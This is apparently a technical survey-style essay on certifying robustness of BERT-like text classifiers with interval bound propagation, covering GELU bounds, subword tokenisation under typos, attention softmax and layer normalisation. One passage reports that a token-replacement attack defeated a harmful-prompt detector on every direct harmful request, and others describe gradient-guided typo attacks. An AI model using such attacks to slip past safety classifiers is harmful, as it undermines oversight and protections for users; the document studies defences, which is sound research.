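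Binary search is cheap. Thirty halvings locate a point of contact to within a billionth of the starting range.

Paulsen and Wang's tool, LinSyn, derives the lines automatically. Given the definition of an activation function and an interval for each of its inputs, it samples the function and uses linear programming to propose a line, or a plane if there are several inputs. A numerical optimiser then estimates how far to shift the line so that it stays on the correct side of the function. Since that estimate may be slightly off, a solver called dReal checks the result rigorously, and LinSyn adjusts the line if the check fails. This typically takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds. At a hundredth of a second each, bounding the 36,864 GELUs that BERT-base applies to one token would take about six minutes if done one after another, which is slow but far from intractable.

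LinSyn bounds the activation as a whole. Paulsen and Wang show the effect of bounding it in parts instead, using SiLU on the interval from −1.5 to 5.5. The verification library auto_LiRPA bounded the sigmoid first and then its product with x, which gave a lower line of about −0.15x − 0.495. At x = 5.5, that line is at −1.32, while SiLU is at 5.48. On its own, this relaxation is worse than a plain interval, whose exact lower end is −0.278, so linear bounds help only if they are well chosen. Replacing the decomposed bounds with LinSyn's often made the final bounds on the networks' outputs two to five times tighter.

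### What the software supports

Much of the trouble with GELU has been missing code, so a tool's lack of support for BERT is little evidence of whether bounds for BERT exist. In 2022, Paulsen and Wang complained that experts had derived linear bounds by hand for only a few common activations, so verification tools either could not handle GELU or had to break it into simpler operations. For their 2024 experiments, Shi and colleagues had to add GELU to the bounding code of the α,β-CROWN verifier. They could not run PRIMA, another verifier, on their GELU networks because it did not support the function.

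By 2026, guaranteed ranges were in practical use for GELU networks. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that run on encrypted data. The encryption scheme allows additions and multiplications but not GELU, so a polynomial replaces it. The polynomial is accurate only within a fixed range and grows without bound outside it. Designers usually estimate that range from sample data. For a GELU network that classifies small colour photographs, Kern and colleagues found slightly altered images that pushed values outside the estimated range in 46.7% of cases, which corrupts the output.

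They then used existing verification methods to compute ranges that no permitted input can leave, and the failures disappeared. Accuracy fell from 77.3% to 75.1%. The networks are feed-forward image classifiers with four hidden layers, much simpler than BERT, but the ranges hold for every permitted input, not just for small changes to one image.

Software also exists for small transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bounds each GELU separately when analysing attention in BERT-tiny and GPT-2 small (124 million parameters).

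Some researchers still describe IBP as requiring monotonic activations, although this obstacle has been removed. Mulagaleti and Bemporad (2025), in *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness*, use IBP to help design controllers for physical systems and describe it as "limited to monotonic activations". They note that other methods, including LinSyn, can handle non-monotonic activations but might require much more computation, and they leave dropping the assumption to future work. The restriction did not affect their example, which uses small networks with a monotonic activation. Their description is accurate for the endpoint rule, but for GELU or SiLU they could have kept IBP and its low computational demands by storing one extra number.

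### Gates

The turning-point method requires an activation with a single input, but gated networks multiply two values that both change when the text changes. Paulsen and Wang describe LSTM gates as computing products such as sigmoid(x) × tanh(y) and x × sigmoid(y), where x and y are different values inside the network.

Interval arithmetic bounds a product by multiplying all four pairs of endpoints and taking the smallest and largest results. This is exact if the two values vary independently, but in a network they usually depend on the same words. Suppose a gate computes SiLU(x) × y, where x lies between −2 and 0 and y equals x + 1. SiLU(x) lies in [−0.278, 0] and y in [−1, 1], so the interval for the product is [−0.278, 0.278]. The true range is about [−0.097, 0.238]. Knowing the exact range of SiLU is of limited use here, because the multiplication is what makes the interval too wide.

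Planes can keep some of the connection. If x is at least ℓₓ and y is at least ℓᵧ, then (x − ℓₓ)(y − ℓᵧ) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ ℓᵧx + ℓₓy − ℓₓℓᵧ.

The upper ends of the two intervals give a second lower plane in the same way, and pairing the lower end of one interval with the upper end of the other gives two upper planes. Any weighted average of two valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane, so Shi and colleagues let the verifier tune the weights. On an LSTM that classifies handwritten digits, bounds of this kind verified 82 of 100 images before the verifier split any intervals. PROVER, a tool specialised for recurrent networks, verified 63. An attack had already succeeded on two images, so at most 98 were verifiable.

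Gates are therefore harder to bound than GELU, but they don't rule out interval bounds, since Jia and colleagues used interval bounds to certify an LSTM, which has gates. BERT's feed-forward layers have no gates, but its attention layers multiply pairs of changing values, as gates do.

### Replacing GELU with ReLU

A designer who wants simpler bounds could replace GELU with ReLU before training. The two functions never differ by more than 0.170, so an exact GELU interval is at most 0.170 wider than the ReLU interval for the same input. The small differences favour ReLU, which turns any interval of negative numbers into the single point 0, while GELU can leave a width of up to 0.170. GELU's slope also reaches 1.129 at x = √2, so it can widen a narrow interval by almost 13%, while ReLU never widens one.

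The experimental evidence on the swap is less direct. Kern and colleagues compare the two functions and favour GELU because polynomials approximate smooth functions more accurately, but their comparison concerns encrypted computation, not the width of bounds. The image transformers in the GenBaB experiments use ReLU and have no GELU counterpart, so they do not show how the swap would affect accuracy or certification.

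Shi and colleagues compared GELU with other activations in small image classifiers that they trained to resist attacks. In networks with four layers of 100 units, linear bounds with tuned lines verified 44 of 100 images for GELU, 28 for the sigmoid, 25 for the hyperbolic tangent and 4 for the sine function, which rises and falls repeatedly. GELU also came first when they allowed larger changes to the pixels. The comparison is rough, because for each network they had removed the images that simpler bounds could already verify and those that an attack could break, so the four sets of images differ. Still, if non-monotonicity were the main obstacle, GELU should have done worse than the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which never decrease.

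## Whether subword tokenisation rules out interval certificates

Exact bounds for GELU are useless without a box of inputs to start from, and Jones and colleagues object that BERT's tokeniser gives the variants of a sentence different lengths, so no single box can hold them. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) write that IBP in general cannot verify insertions and deletions because it requires a fixed input length.

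### How four typos change a sentence

BERT's tokeniser, WordPiece, keeps a word whole if it is in the vocabulary. Otherwise it splits off the longest piece at the start of the word that is in the vocabulary, then repeats this on the rest. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, show the result for a line from a film review: "that loves its characters and communicates something rather beautiful about human nature". They replaced random letters with neighbours on the keyboard, which turned "its" into "8ts", "and" into "abd", "rather" into "rathee" and "nature" into "natuee". In the table, ## marks a piece that continues a word.

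| Position | Original | With typos |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | that, loves | that, loves |
| 3 | its | 8 |
| 4 | characters | ##ts |
| 5 | and | characters |
| 6 | communicate | abd |
| 7 | ##s | communicate |
| 8 | something | ##s |
| 9 | rather | something |
| 10 | beautiful | rat |
| 11 | about | ##hee |
| 12 | human | beautiful |
| 13 | nature | about |
| 14 | – | human |
| 15 | – | nat |
| 16 | – | ##ue |
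| 17 | – | ##e |

Each typo replaces one letter, so the character count stays the same, but the token count rises from 13 to 17. "abd" stays whole because it is in the vocabulary, while "natuee" breaks into three pieces. Added letters can also split a word. In an example from *Adv-BERT* (2020), "robustnesss", with an extra s, becomes "robust", "##ness" and "##s". Synonyms can change the count too. "Communicates" takes two pieces here, so a one-piece synonym would shorten the sentence by one token.

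After the second position, no position holds the same piece in both versions, although eight of the twelve words are unchanged. "Beautiful" is unaltered but moves from position 10 to position 12, so it gets a different position vector and its input to the first layer changes. Excluding BERT's special markers, the number of tokens grows from 13 to 17, so each attention head scores 289 pairs of tokens instead of 169, and softmax divides its weights among more tokens.

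BERT can process either version, but describing both with one set of intervals is difficult because the first has 13 × 768 = 9,984 coordinates and the second has 13,056.

### Gradient-based training

Jones and colleagues object to adversarial training with projected gradient descent for the same reason. The attack perturbs the embeddings of the original sentence, so every point it reaches has 9,984 coordinates, and it cannot reach a misspelt sentence that has 13,056.

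The conclusion that gradient-based search is "impossible" is true of these continuous steps but too strong in general. An attacker can still use a gradient to find the words that matter most, misspell them, and run the tokeniser again. *Adv-BERT* describes such an attack. On film-review sentences, one typo in the word with the largest gradient cut BERT's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.0%, while a typo in a random word cut it only to 86.1%.

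Training can also handle some changes by search and others by abstraction, which means computing bounds over a whole set of inputs. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020) do this in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, where the user defines the insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps. The search can try sentences of different lengths one at a time, but it proves nothing about the sentences it skips. A certificate has to cover every allowed sentence, so changes in length are a bigger problem for certified training than for adversarial training.

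### Counting the alignments

Suppose, as an illustration, that a sentence has 20 words and the attacker can make each word take either one or two tokens. An alignment is a list of how many tokens each word takes. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 alignments, but only 21 possible total lengths, from 20 to 40 tokens.

One can group the variants by total length, or pad each one with blank tokens at the end until it has 40 tokens, and then draw one box per position. This takes very few boxes, but they are wide. BERT's software can already mask the blank tokens so that attention ignores them.

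Position 10 holds the start of the 10th word if the first nine words take one token each, and the end of the 5th word if the first five take two tokens each. The words between them can land there too, so the box for position 10 has to cover the substitutes for six words. The box for position 20 has to cover the substitutes for eleven. Fixing the total number of tokens helps only when that total is close to the minimum or maximum possible. With 21 tokens, position 10 can hold pieces of only two words, but with 30 tokens it can again hold pieces of six.

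Abad Rocamora and colleagues describe the consequence for a model that reads characters. If an attacker may replace a character at any position, the box for each position has to contain every character in the alphabet. Together the boxes contain every possible text of the same length as the original, even if the attacker may change only one character. The model could be certified only if it gave the same answer to all of them.

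### Keeping the number of tokens fixed

The simplest solution is to allow only substitutes with as many tokens as the original word. The boxes are then as narrow as in a word-based classifier, but the proof covers a weaker attacker. Of the four typos in the film-review line, this rule would allow only "abd". It is less restrictive for synonyms, since common words are usually single tokens.

Published transformer verifiers mostly avoid changes in length in a similar way. The 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues keeps the number of vectors fixed. They trained their own transformers of up to three layers and left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly, not because of its tokeniser. DeepT, another transformer certification method listed in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, has the same restriction. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that both methods consider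 only replacements.

### Word and character vocabularies

A word-level vocabulary gives each word exactly one token and maps every misspelling outside the vocabulary to the same "unknown" token. This makes typos easy to enclose, because the box for a word only has to contain the word itself, the unknown token and any real words that a typo can produce. But the unknown token doesn't identify the word that was misspelt.

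Kumar and colleagues tried this with BERT by replacing WordPiece with a tokeniser that splits text only at spaces and similar boundaries. On STS-B, a dataset of sentence pairs scored for similarity, the correlation between BERT's scores and the reference scores fell from 0.89 to 0.69 on clean text. With typos in 10% of the characters, the correlation was 0.65 with WordPiece and 0.41 without. They changed the tokeniser during fine-tuning and testing but did not pretrain BERT again. A BERT pretrained on whole words might do much better, but this would mean giving up the existing pretrained model, which was the reason for using BERT.

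Certification work on word substitutions still often starts from whole words. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) certifies LSTMs and convolutional networks, and it defines a sentence as a sequence of words with one embedding each, so the length problem does not arise.

Character-level models solve a different part of the problem. The four typos in the film-review line change only four positions and leave its length at 88 characters, counting spaces. Huang and colleagues' certificates against swapped letters rely on this. But Jones and colleagues' attacker can also insert or delete letters, which changes the length again, so a character-level model does not remove the obstacle in that case. Self-attention also needs more computation, since 88 characters give 7,744 scores per head, compared with 169 for 13 WordPiece tokens.

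### Keeping subwords and covering every length

Someone who wants to keep BERT's tokeniser can compute a separate certificate for each alignment. Within one alignment, all variants have the same length, and each position belongs to the same word in every variant. If all the alignments pass, the model gives the same answer for every variant, so the certificates together form a valid interval certificate for BERT, even against typos that change the number of tokens.

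Many variants share the same alignment. If no typo splits a word into more than four pieces, the 431,842,320 variants of "the movie was miserable" fall into at most 4⁴ = 256 alignments.

For longer sentences, the computing time depends on how many words the attacker may change. If each of 20 words can take one or two tokens, there are 1,048,576 alignments. Each interval computation takes two network runs, so a machine doing 1,000 runs a second would need about 35 minutes. For 40 words it would need about 70 years. But if the attacker could alter at most two of the 20 words, and each altered word gained at most one token, there would be only 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 alignments, which would take less than half a second.

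Blank tokens can also cover all the alignments at once if they go inside the words instead of at the end of the sentence. Each of the 20 words gets two slots, and the second holds either a real piece or a blank. Attention depends on token order only through the position vectors, and BERT's other operations work on each position separately. The network therefore gives the same output as BERT would on the sentence without blanks, as long as the mask hides the blanks and each real piece keeps the position vector it would have in that shorter sentence.

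IBP can treat the mask as a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the token's weight before softmax normalises the weights. This is sound because the interval includes both possible mask values, 0 for a blank and 1 for a real piece. One interval computation then covers all 1,048,576 alignments.

However, the bounds become looser. Suppose attention averages two tokens that are always present and one optional token, all with equal scores and the value 1. The average is 1 whether or not the optional token is present. Interval arithmetic bounds both the sum of the values and the sum of the weights between 2 and 3, so it bounds their ratio between 0.67 and 1.5. In this example the bounds are easy to tighten, since an average can't lie outside the range of the values being averaged.

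The position vectors cause another loss. The 10th word can start anywhere from position 10 to 19, depending on how many earlier words have split, so its box has to cover ten position vectors even if the attacker isn't allowed to change that word. The boxes also don't capture that words shift together. If the 10th word starts five positions late, the 11th must start at least five positions late too, but the boxes still include the 11th word's original position.

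With one box per position, the box for position 10 covers pieces of six words but only one position vector, whereas with slots, each box covers the pieces of one word but several position vectors. Finding out which boxes are narrower would require measuring BERT's embeddings.

### One vector per word

A model could also combine the pieces of each word into one vector before the transformer layers. There would then be one vector per word, so splitting a word into more pieces would not shift the words after it. To get the box for a word, IBP would pass each variant of the word, however many pieces it had, through the combining step and take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.

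The number of variants is manageable because the model combines the pieces of each word separately. In "the movie was miserable", the four words have 78, 182, 78 and 390 allowed spellings. The sentence therefore has 431,842,320 variants (the product of these numbers), but only 728 strings (their sum) have to pass through the combining step. The approach fails if the attacker may insert or delete spaces, since that changes the number of words.

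BERT learned to work with subword pieces, so its layers would need further training, and perhaps new pretraining, before they could use the combined vectors. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) gives some evidence that models with a word-level stage can cope well with damaged spelling. It compares a language model that combines byte-level and word-level processing with one that uses an ordinary tokeniser. The tests scrambled, randomised or deleted 10% of the characters in each word, or put the whole prompt in capitals. The hierarchical model lost less accuracy, and with capitals the ordinary model's loss was three times as large. These results are measurements on particular altered prompts, so they don't certify anything.

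A verifier could draw the box even later, after the network has merged all positions into a single vector. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, Huang and colleagues draw it after their network's pooling layer. This takes one pass through the earlier layers for each single replacement, which can mean tens of thousands of passes for a long text. Those passes were short in the small networks of 2019. BERT has no such step before the end of its twelfth layer, so waiting until then would mean running almost the whole network on every variant, which is no better than checking them all.

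Robust encodings and word-level smoothing avoid the problem altogether, because they change the text before the tokeniser splits it.

### Certificates for insertions and deletions

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' claim that IBP cannot handle changes in length is too broad. They say in their own introduction that earlier methods can handle removing stop words (very common words such as "the") and duplicating words, both of which change a text's length.

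Bouri and colleagues cite ARC (Abstractive Recursive Certification), a method that works on LSTMs. They explain that ARC starts from a list of permitted string transformations, encloses the resulting inputs in a box and propagates the box with IBP. A recurrent network suits this approach because its internal state has the same size after 12 words as after 13. A single box can therefore hold the states the network reaches with and without a deleted word. Bouri and colleagues add that ARC becomes less effective as the number of allowed substitutions grows.

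BERT keeps one vector per token in every layer, so the method does not carry over directly. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) extends it to some transformers. In a decoder-only transformer, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. For a fixed query, attention divides one sum over the tokens by another, and a program can compute both sums one token at a time, much as a recurrent network updates its state. The paper's verifier, ARC-Tran, uses this equivalence and carefully tracks position encodings. It is meant to cover arbitrary changes to the input, including those that alter its length.

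ARC-Tran is the closest of these methods to what BERT needs, but the equivalence in the paper's title applies to one-layer decoder-only models. BERT has 12 layers, and each position attends to later tokens as well as earlier ones. From the second layer on, the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence, so reading the tokens from left to right no longer separates their effects.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid boxes and limit how much the model's output can change with each edit. They measure edits by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Let g(S) be the margin between the true class and a rival for the text S. Their method, LipsLev, finds a constant G such that

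|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G × distance(S, S′)

for every other text S′. G is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the margin can change. If the margin is 2.5 and G is 1, two edits can lower the margin to 0.5 at most, so the prediction is safe against any two edits.

LipsLev computes G by multiplying one factor per layer. The embedding layer's factor is the largest change that one edit can cause. Inserting or deleting a character changes the input by the size of that character's embedding, and replacing a character changes it by the distance between the old and new embeddings. A convolutional layer's factor is the sum of the sizes of the weight matrices for each position in its window. The final factor comes from the difference between the two classes' output weights. Training keeps these factors small, and a certificate then needs only one run of the network.

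On AG-News, a dataset of news items, LipsLev verified 38.80% of test texts against one edit and 13.93% against two. Few methods give deterministic guarantees of this kind, but the attacker is weak because it can make only one or two edits, whereas Jones and colleagues' attacker could make 20 typos in a 20-word sentence.

LipsLev also covers only convolutional classifiers that read characters. Convolution treats a word the same way wherever it appears, and these classifiers sum the vectors from all positions before the final layer, so an inserted character has only a local effect. In BERT, an inserted token moves every later token to a new position vector, so an edit near the start changes almost the whole input. Extending LipsLev to BERT would require bounds on the effect of these shifts, as well as Lipschitz factors for attention and layer normalisation.

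### From embeddings back to text

The one-certificate-per-alignment method shows that subword tokenisation does not rule out interval certificates in principle, and it is practical against a few typos. It is impractical against an attacker who can misspell every word, because there are too many alignments to check separately. The slot method would be fast enough, but its boxes may be too wide after 12 layers of BERT. Work on this case is unfinished, including work on the link between the text an attacker can write and the intervals a verifier uses.

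In October 2026, some new work still lacked a formal link between certificates on embeddings and changes to text. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, uses IBP on a small state space model, which reads tokens one at a time and updates a state of fixed size. The certificates allow every coordinate of every embedding to move by up to δ. Thapliyal notes that formally connecting them to text would require combining the intervals with the tokeniser's map from text to embeddings, and leaves this out of scope.

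The gap matters even for this model, which has a word-level vocabulary of only 3,000 entries. With δ = 0.0001, Thapliyal certified 59% of the test comments that the model correctly classified as toxic or harmless. But this δ is well below the average distance between the embeddings of a word and the same word with a letter missing. With δ = 0.001, large enough to reach some of the closest synonyms, the share fell to about 26%.

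Thapliyal also attacked a larger, uncertified state space classifier that detects harmful prompts. Small gradient-guided shifts of the embeddings lowered its average score only from 3.681 to 3.675 and changed none of its decisions on 20 prompts. An attack that instead replaced whole tokens, using the model's weights to choose them, succeeded on every direct harmful request.

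## What interval arithmetic loses in attention and layer normalisation

Suppose the attacker may only swap words for others with the same number of tokens, and the verifier bounds GELU exactly. The input then fits into one box, and the first two obstacles that Jones and colleagues named are gone. But the box must still pass through self-attention, a residual connection and layer normalisation before it reaches the first GELU. Their objection omits these steps, although attention and layer normalisation can widen intervals far more than GELU does.

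### The rules for products and softmax

Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. All four can vary, so attention needs the additional rules of Jia and colleagues. As for gates, the bounds on each product are the smallest and largest of the four products of the two factors' endpoints. An attention score is a dot product, so its lower and upper bounds are the sums of the lower and upper bounds on the individual products.

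Softmax then turns the scores into weights. The weight of token c is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

upper weight = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)),

lower weight = exp(ℓ_c) / (exp(ℓ_c) + Σ exp(uⱼ)),

where the sums run over all tokens j other than c.

These bounds on a single weight are exact as long as the scores vary independently. For two tokens with scores in [−1, 1], the softmax rule puts each weight in [0.119, 0.881]. Dividing the interval for exp(s₁) by the interval for the sum of both exponentials would instead give [0.068, 3.69], which includes weights far above 1. This happens because the division treats the numerator and denominator as independent, although exp(s₁) appears in both.

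### Query-key products

In BERT-base, each query and key in an attention head has 64 numbers, and the attention score is their dot product divided by 8. Suppose each of these numbers is 1 or −1 on the original text and can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The interval for each product is then 0.4 wide, the interval for their sum is 25.6 wide, and the interval for the score is 3.2 wide. Raising a token's score by 3.2 multiplies its attention weight relative to the other tokens by about 25.

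With 64-dimensional queries and keys, attention divides each dot product by 8, the square root of 64. This scaling suits sums in which positive and negative terms partly cancel, because their typical size grows with the square root of the number of terms. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum as if all 64 products could reach their worst values together, so the width of the interval grows in proportion to the number of terms.

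In the first layer, a word with eight substitutes can produce only nine different keys, and few are likely to push all 64 numbers in the worst direction at once, but the interval box includes every combination of values in the 64 ranges. A simpler loss occurs when a token attends to itself, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that the query and key come from the same vector. If both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is x², which lies in [0, 1], but the interval product rule gives [−1, 1].

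The scores for one position also share a query, so they tend to move together. Suppose the first of two scores lies in [−1, 1] and the second is always 1 lower. The first weight is then always 0.731, but bounding the scores separately gives the interval [0.269, 0.953]. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) computes its bounds from intervals for those differences. These intervals can be tighter than the ones obtained by subtracting one score interval from another. In this example, the difference is always 1, so the bound is exact.

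Zhang and colleagues, in their 2026 analysis of attention in BERT-tiny and GPT-2, give a rough measure of how much precision IBP loses in the query-key step. They checked how often a method could prove that a position's most-attended token stays the same when every embedding coordinate moves slightly. In the first layer of a toy transformer, IBP proved this in 57.5% of cases. A method that keeps the products exact, as polynomials in the input changes, proved it in 85.0%, and attacks changed the top token in all the rest. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, IBP proved it in 52.3% of cases and the polynomial method in 70.2%, while attacks showed that no method could exceed 72.7%. GPT-2 applies layer normalisation before attention, so part of that gap may come from the normalisation. The input changes were also tiny, a few per cent of the distance to the nearest other token.

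The hardness that Ataei proves for a single head arises only when the query varies. If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token, and an efficient method finds the exact worst case even when the keys and values range over boxes. In the attention model that Jia and colleagues certified in 2019, the attacker could change only one of the two sentences being compared, so every score also multiplies a fixed vector by a varying one. The model's high certified accuracy after IBP training is therefore weaker evidence about self-attention, where both vectors vary.

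### The forgotten sum

Attention then averages the values using the softmax weights. If the two tokens from the earlier example, whose weights each lie in [0.119, 0.881], both have the value 10, the output is 10 for any possible weights because the weights sum to 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each weighted value separately, gets [1.19, 8.81] for both, and adds the two intervals to get about [2.4, 17.6]. The lower end uses weights that sum to 0.238, and the upper end uses weights that sum to 1.762.

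This loss depends on the part that all the values share, which has no effect on how the text influences the output. If the values were 0 instead of 10, the interval would be a single point, and if they were 100, it would be ten times as wide as it is with 10.

Interval arithmetic also loses the dependence between a token's attention weight and its value, which are both computed from the token's embedding. Suppose the first of two tokens has score 0 and value 0, and the second has score t and value 2 − t, with t between −1 and 1. Raising the second token's score lowers its value, so the attention output stays between 0.731 and 1. The second token's weight lies in [0.269, 0.731] and its value in [1, 3], so interval arithmetic bounds the output by [0.269, 2.193], which is about seven times as wide as the true range. The upper bound combines the largest weight, which requires t = 1, with the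 largest value, which requires t = −1.

The residual connection causes a similar loss, because the two vectors it adds depend on the same words. If a coordinate x lies between 0 and 1 and attention contributes −x/2 to it, the sum is x/2 and lies between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic instead adds [0, 1] and [−0.5, 0], which gives [−0.5, 1].

### Keeping the sum-to-one constraint

The verifier can recover much of the tightness lost in the weighted average by using the fact that the weights sum to 1. Clipping the output interval to the range of the values, as with the optional tokens in the slot method, takes the least computation. In the example with two values of 10, clipping gives exactly 10.

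A tighter method finds the worst-case weights that lie within their intervals and sum to 1. To get an upper bound, it starts with every weight at its lower limit, then gives the remaining weight to the tokens with the highest values first, up to each weight's upper limit. Suppose the two values lie in [9, 10] and [0, 1]. Each weight starts at 0.119, the first token receives the remaining 0.762, and the upper bound is 0.881 × 10 + 0.119 × 1 = 8.93. Without the constraint it would be 9.69. The gain is much smaller than before because the constraint removes weight only from the second token, whose value is at most 1.

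Zhang and colleagues show that this greedy method gives the exact range of the average for the given weight and value intervals. It sorts the values and then makes one pass through the tokens. Ataei's version, which also limits the total shift in the weights, handled a million tokens in 1.4 seconds once the score intervals and the extreme values were known.

Plain interval arithmetic can also use the constraint through a change of formula. For any fixed number c,

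Σ wⱼvⱼ = c + Σ wⱼ(vⱼ − c),

because the weights sum to 1. Choosing c in the middle of the values removes their common part before the multiplication. With two values of 10 and c = 10, every product on the right is zero and the output is exactly 10. This takes hardly any extra computation, so a run of IBP on BERT that leaves it out makes the method look worse than it has to be.

How much the constraint matters depends on the property to be proved. In a toy transformer with two heads and six tokens, Zhang and colleagues bounded the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly a head spreads its attention. With six tokens, entropy ranges from 0 to 1.79. IBP's intervals were about 1.46 wide, which is nearly vacuous, while the constrained method's were 0.02 to 0.14 wide. But on the same model, IBP was within 10 percentage points of the constrained method at proving that the top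 token stays the same or that it keeps a given share of the attention.

According to Wei and colleagues, a 2021 transformer verifier by Bonaert and colleagues enforces the sum constraint, whereas the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues does not. Enforcing it does not remove the other losses. It makes no difference in the example where the score rises as the value falls, because the first token's value is 0 and the token therefore adds nothing to the output, whatever its weight. To avoid this loss, a verifier has to track weights and values together.

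### Dividing by the standard deviation

Layer normalisation computes

wᵢ(xᵢ − μ)/σ + bᵢ, with σ = √((1/d) Σ (xⱼ − μ)² + ε),

where μ is the mean of the d coordinates, wᵢ and bᵢ are the learned scale and shift, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

For two coordinates, with x₁ in [2, 4] and x₂ in [0, 1], layer normalisation without ε or the learned scale and shift always gives 1 as the first output. The centred value of x₁ is (x₁ − x₂)/2, and so is the standard deviation, because x₁ is always larger than x₂. Both lie in [0.5, 2], and dividing one interval by the other gives [0.25, 4].

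If the verifier first bounds the mean by [1, 2.5] and then subtracts it from x₁, it gets [−0.5, 3] for the centred value instead of [0.5, 2], because the subtraction ignores the mean's dependence on x₁. The centred value of x₂ becomes [−2.5, 0]. Both intervals include zero, so the lower bound on the standard deviation is zero and the quotient has no finite bound. Treating the subtraction of the mean as a single affine map avoids this.

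The same thing happens with correct centring once the input intervals are wide enough. If x₂ may go up to 1.9, the output interval is [0.025, 40], although the true output is still always 1. If x₂ may go up to 2.5, the centred values can reach zero, and only ε keeps the bound finite. Zhang and colleagues use ε = 10⁻⁵, which keeps σ above 0.0032, so the division can still multiply an interval by 316.

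With 768 coordinates, the bound deteriorates gradually, because the lower bound on σ reaches zero only when every centred interval contains zero. The table illustrates this for centred values that follow a standard normal distribution and all have the same radius. The last column is for a coordinate whose output is 1 on the unchanged text.

| Radius of each centred value | Lower bound on σ | Interval after division |
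|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.65 | [0.35, 2.3] |
| 1 | 0.39 | [0, 5.2] |
| 2 | 0.11 | [−9.3, 28] |
| 3 | 0.02 | [−99, 198] |

In a real network, the centred values can all approach zero at once only if the whole vector becomes almost constant. The box allows them to do so without this condition because each coordinate has its own interval.

Layer normalisation, like softmax, has a constraint that helps tighten the bounds. Ignoring ε, its outputs before the learned scale and shift sum to zero, and their squares sum to d. Zhang and colleagues derive from this that no coordinate can exceed √(d − 1) in size, whatever the input. For two coordinates the limit is 1, which tightens [0.25, 4] to [0.25, 1]. For BERT's 768 coordinates it is 27.7, so the last interval in the table shrinks to [−27.7, 27.7]. The limit stops the bounds from growing indefinitely across layers. But normalised coordinates are typically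 about 1 in size, so an interval that wide gives almost no information about them.

### Removing the division

Shi and colleagues changed the architecture instead. They found that linear relaxation has the same weakness as intervals here, because its lower bound on (xᵢ − μ)² is zero whenever the range of xᵢ − μ includes zero. They therefore dropped the standard deviation and used

wᵢ(xᵢ − μ) + bᵢ.

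This is an affine map, so the centre-and-radius rule covers it.

They trained small transformers from scratch on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). On each dataset, they trained one model with standard layer normalisation, one with the altered version and one with none. For each model, they computed how far one word's embedding could move, in Euclidean distance, before the proof failed. They also tried replacing the word with every other word in the vocabulary to find the nearest one that changed the prediction. In the table, the first number is accuracy in per cent, and the second is the certified distance as a percentage of the distance to that nearest word.

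| Model | Standard | Altered | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7 / 0.13 | 91.5 / 48 | 91.4 / 49 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0 / 0.016 | 91.5 / 14 | 91.5 / 15 |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0 / 0.082 | 83.2 / 69 | 83.0 / 71 |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5 / 0.017 | 83.5 / 50 | 83.5 / 50 |

With standard layer normalisation, the certificates covered less than a five-hundredth of the distance to a real change of label. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised this to at least about a seventh, and changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. These fractions are a fairer comparison than the distances themselves, because a distance of 1 may not mean the same in all three versions. The standard models normalise the embeddings before anything else, which removes their overall scale.

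This experiment used 10 sentences per model and computed bounds by linear relaxation, so it does not measure how much IBP would gain. The improvement comes from avoiding a lower bound on the standard deviation that collapses towards zero, a problem both methods share.

It is less clear that the change would suit BERT. Leaving out layer normalisation worked about as well as altering it, which suggests that these shallow models hardly needed it. Layer normalisation serves largely to stabilise the training of deep networks, and a comparison of one-layer and two-layer models cannot show how BERT's 12 layers would train without the division. Simply deleting the division from a pretrained BERT would not work either, because its later weights were trained on normalised inputs.

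The altered version loses the limit of √(d − 1), and subtracting the mean still widens the box. If all 768 coordinates have the same radius, the affine rule multiplies that radius by 2(1 − 1/768), which is almost 2, because in the worst case one coordinate goes up while all the others go down.

### Long sequences

The loss from ignoring that the attention weights sum to 1 grows with the number of tokens at first and then levels off, even though each token adds another uncertain weight. Suppose every score lies in [−1, 1] and every value is 10, so the true output is always 10.

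| Number of tokens | Interval for the output |
|---|---|
| 2 | [2.4, 17.6] |
| 10 | [1.5, 45.1] |
| 100 | [1.4, 69.5] |
| 512 | [1.4, 73.0] |

Ataei proves the general rule behind these figures. If no score interval is wider than Δ, the upper ends of the weights sum to at most e^Δ, however many tokens there are. Here Δ is 2 and e² is 7.39, so the output's upper bound is at most 73.9. In the illustration with 64 products per score, Δ was 3.2, which gives a limit of 245. Narrowing the score intervals therefore matters more than shortening the text. If the weights are also required to sum to one, the part common to all the values no longer loosens the bound. Ataei's greedy bound exceeds the true worst case by at most Δ times half the spread of the values, again for any number of tokens.

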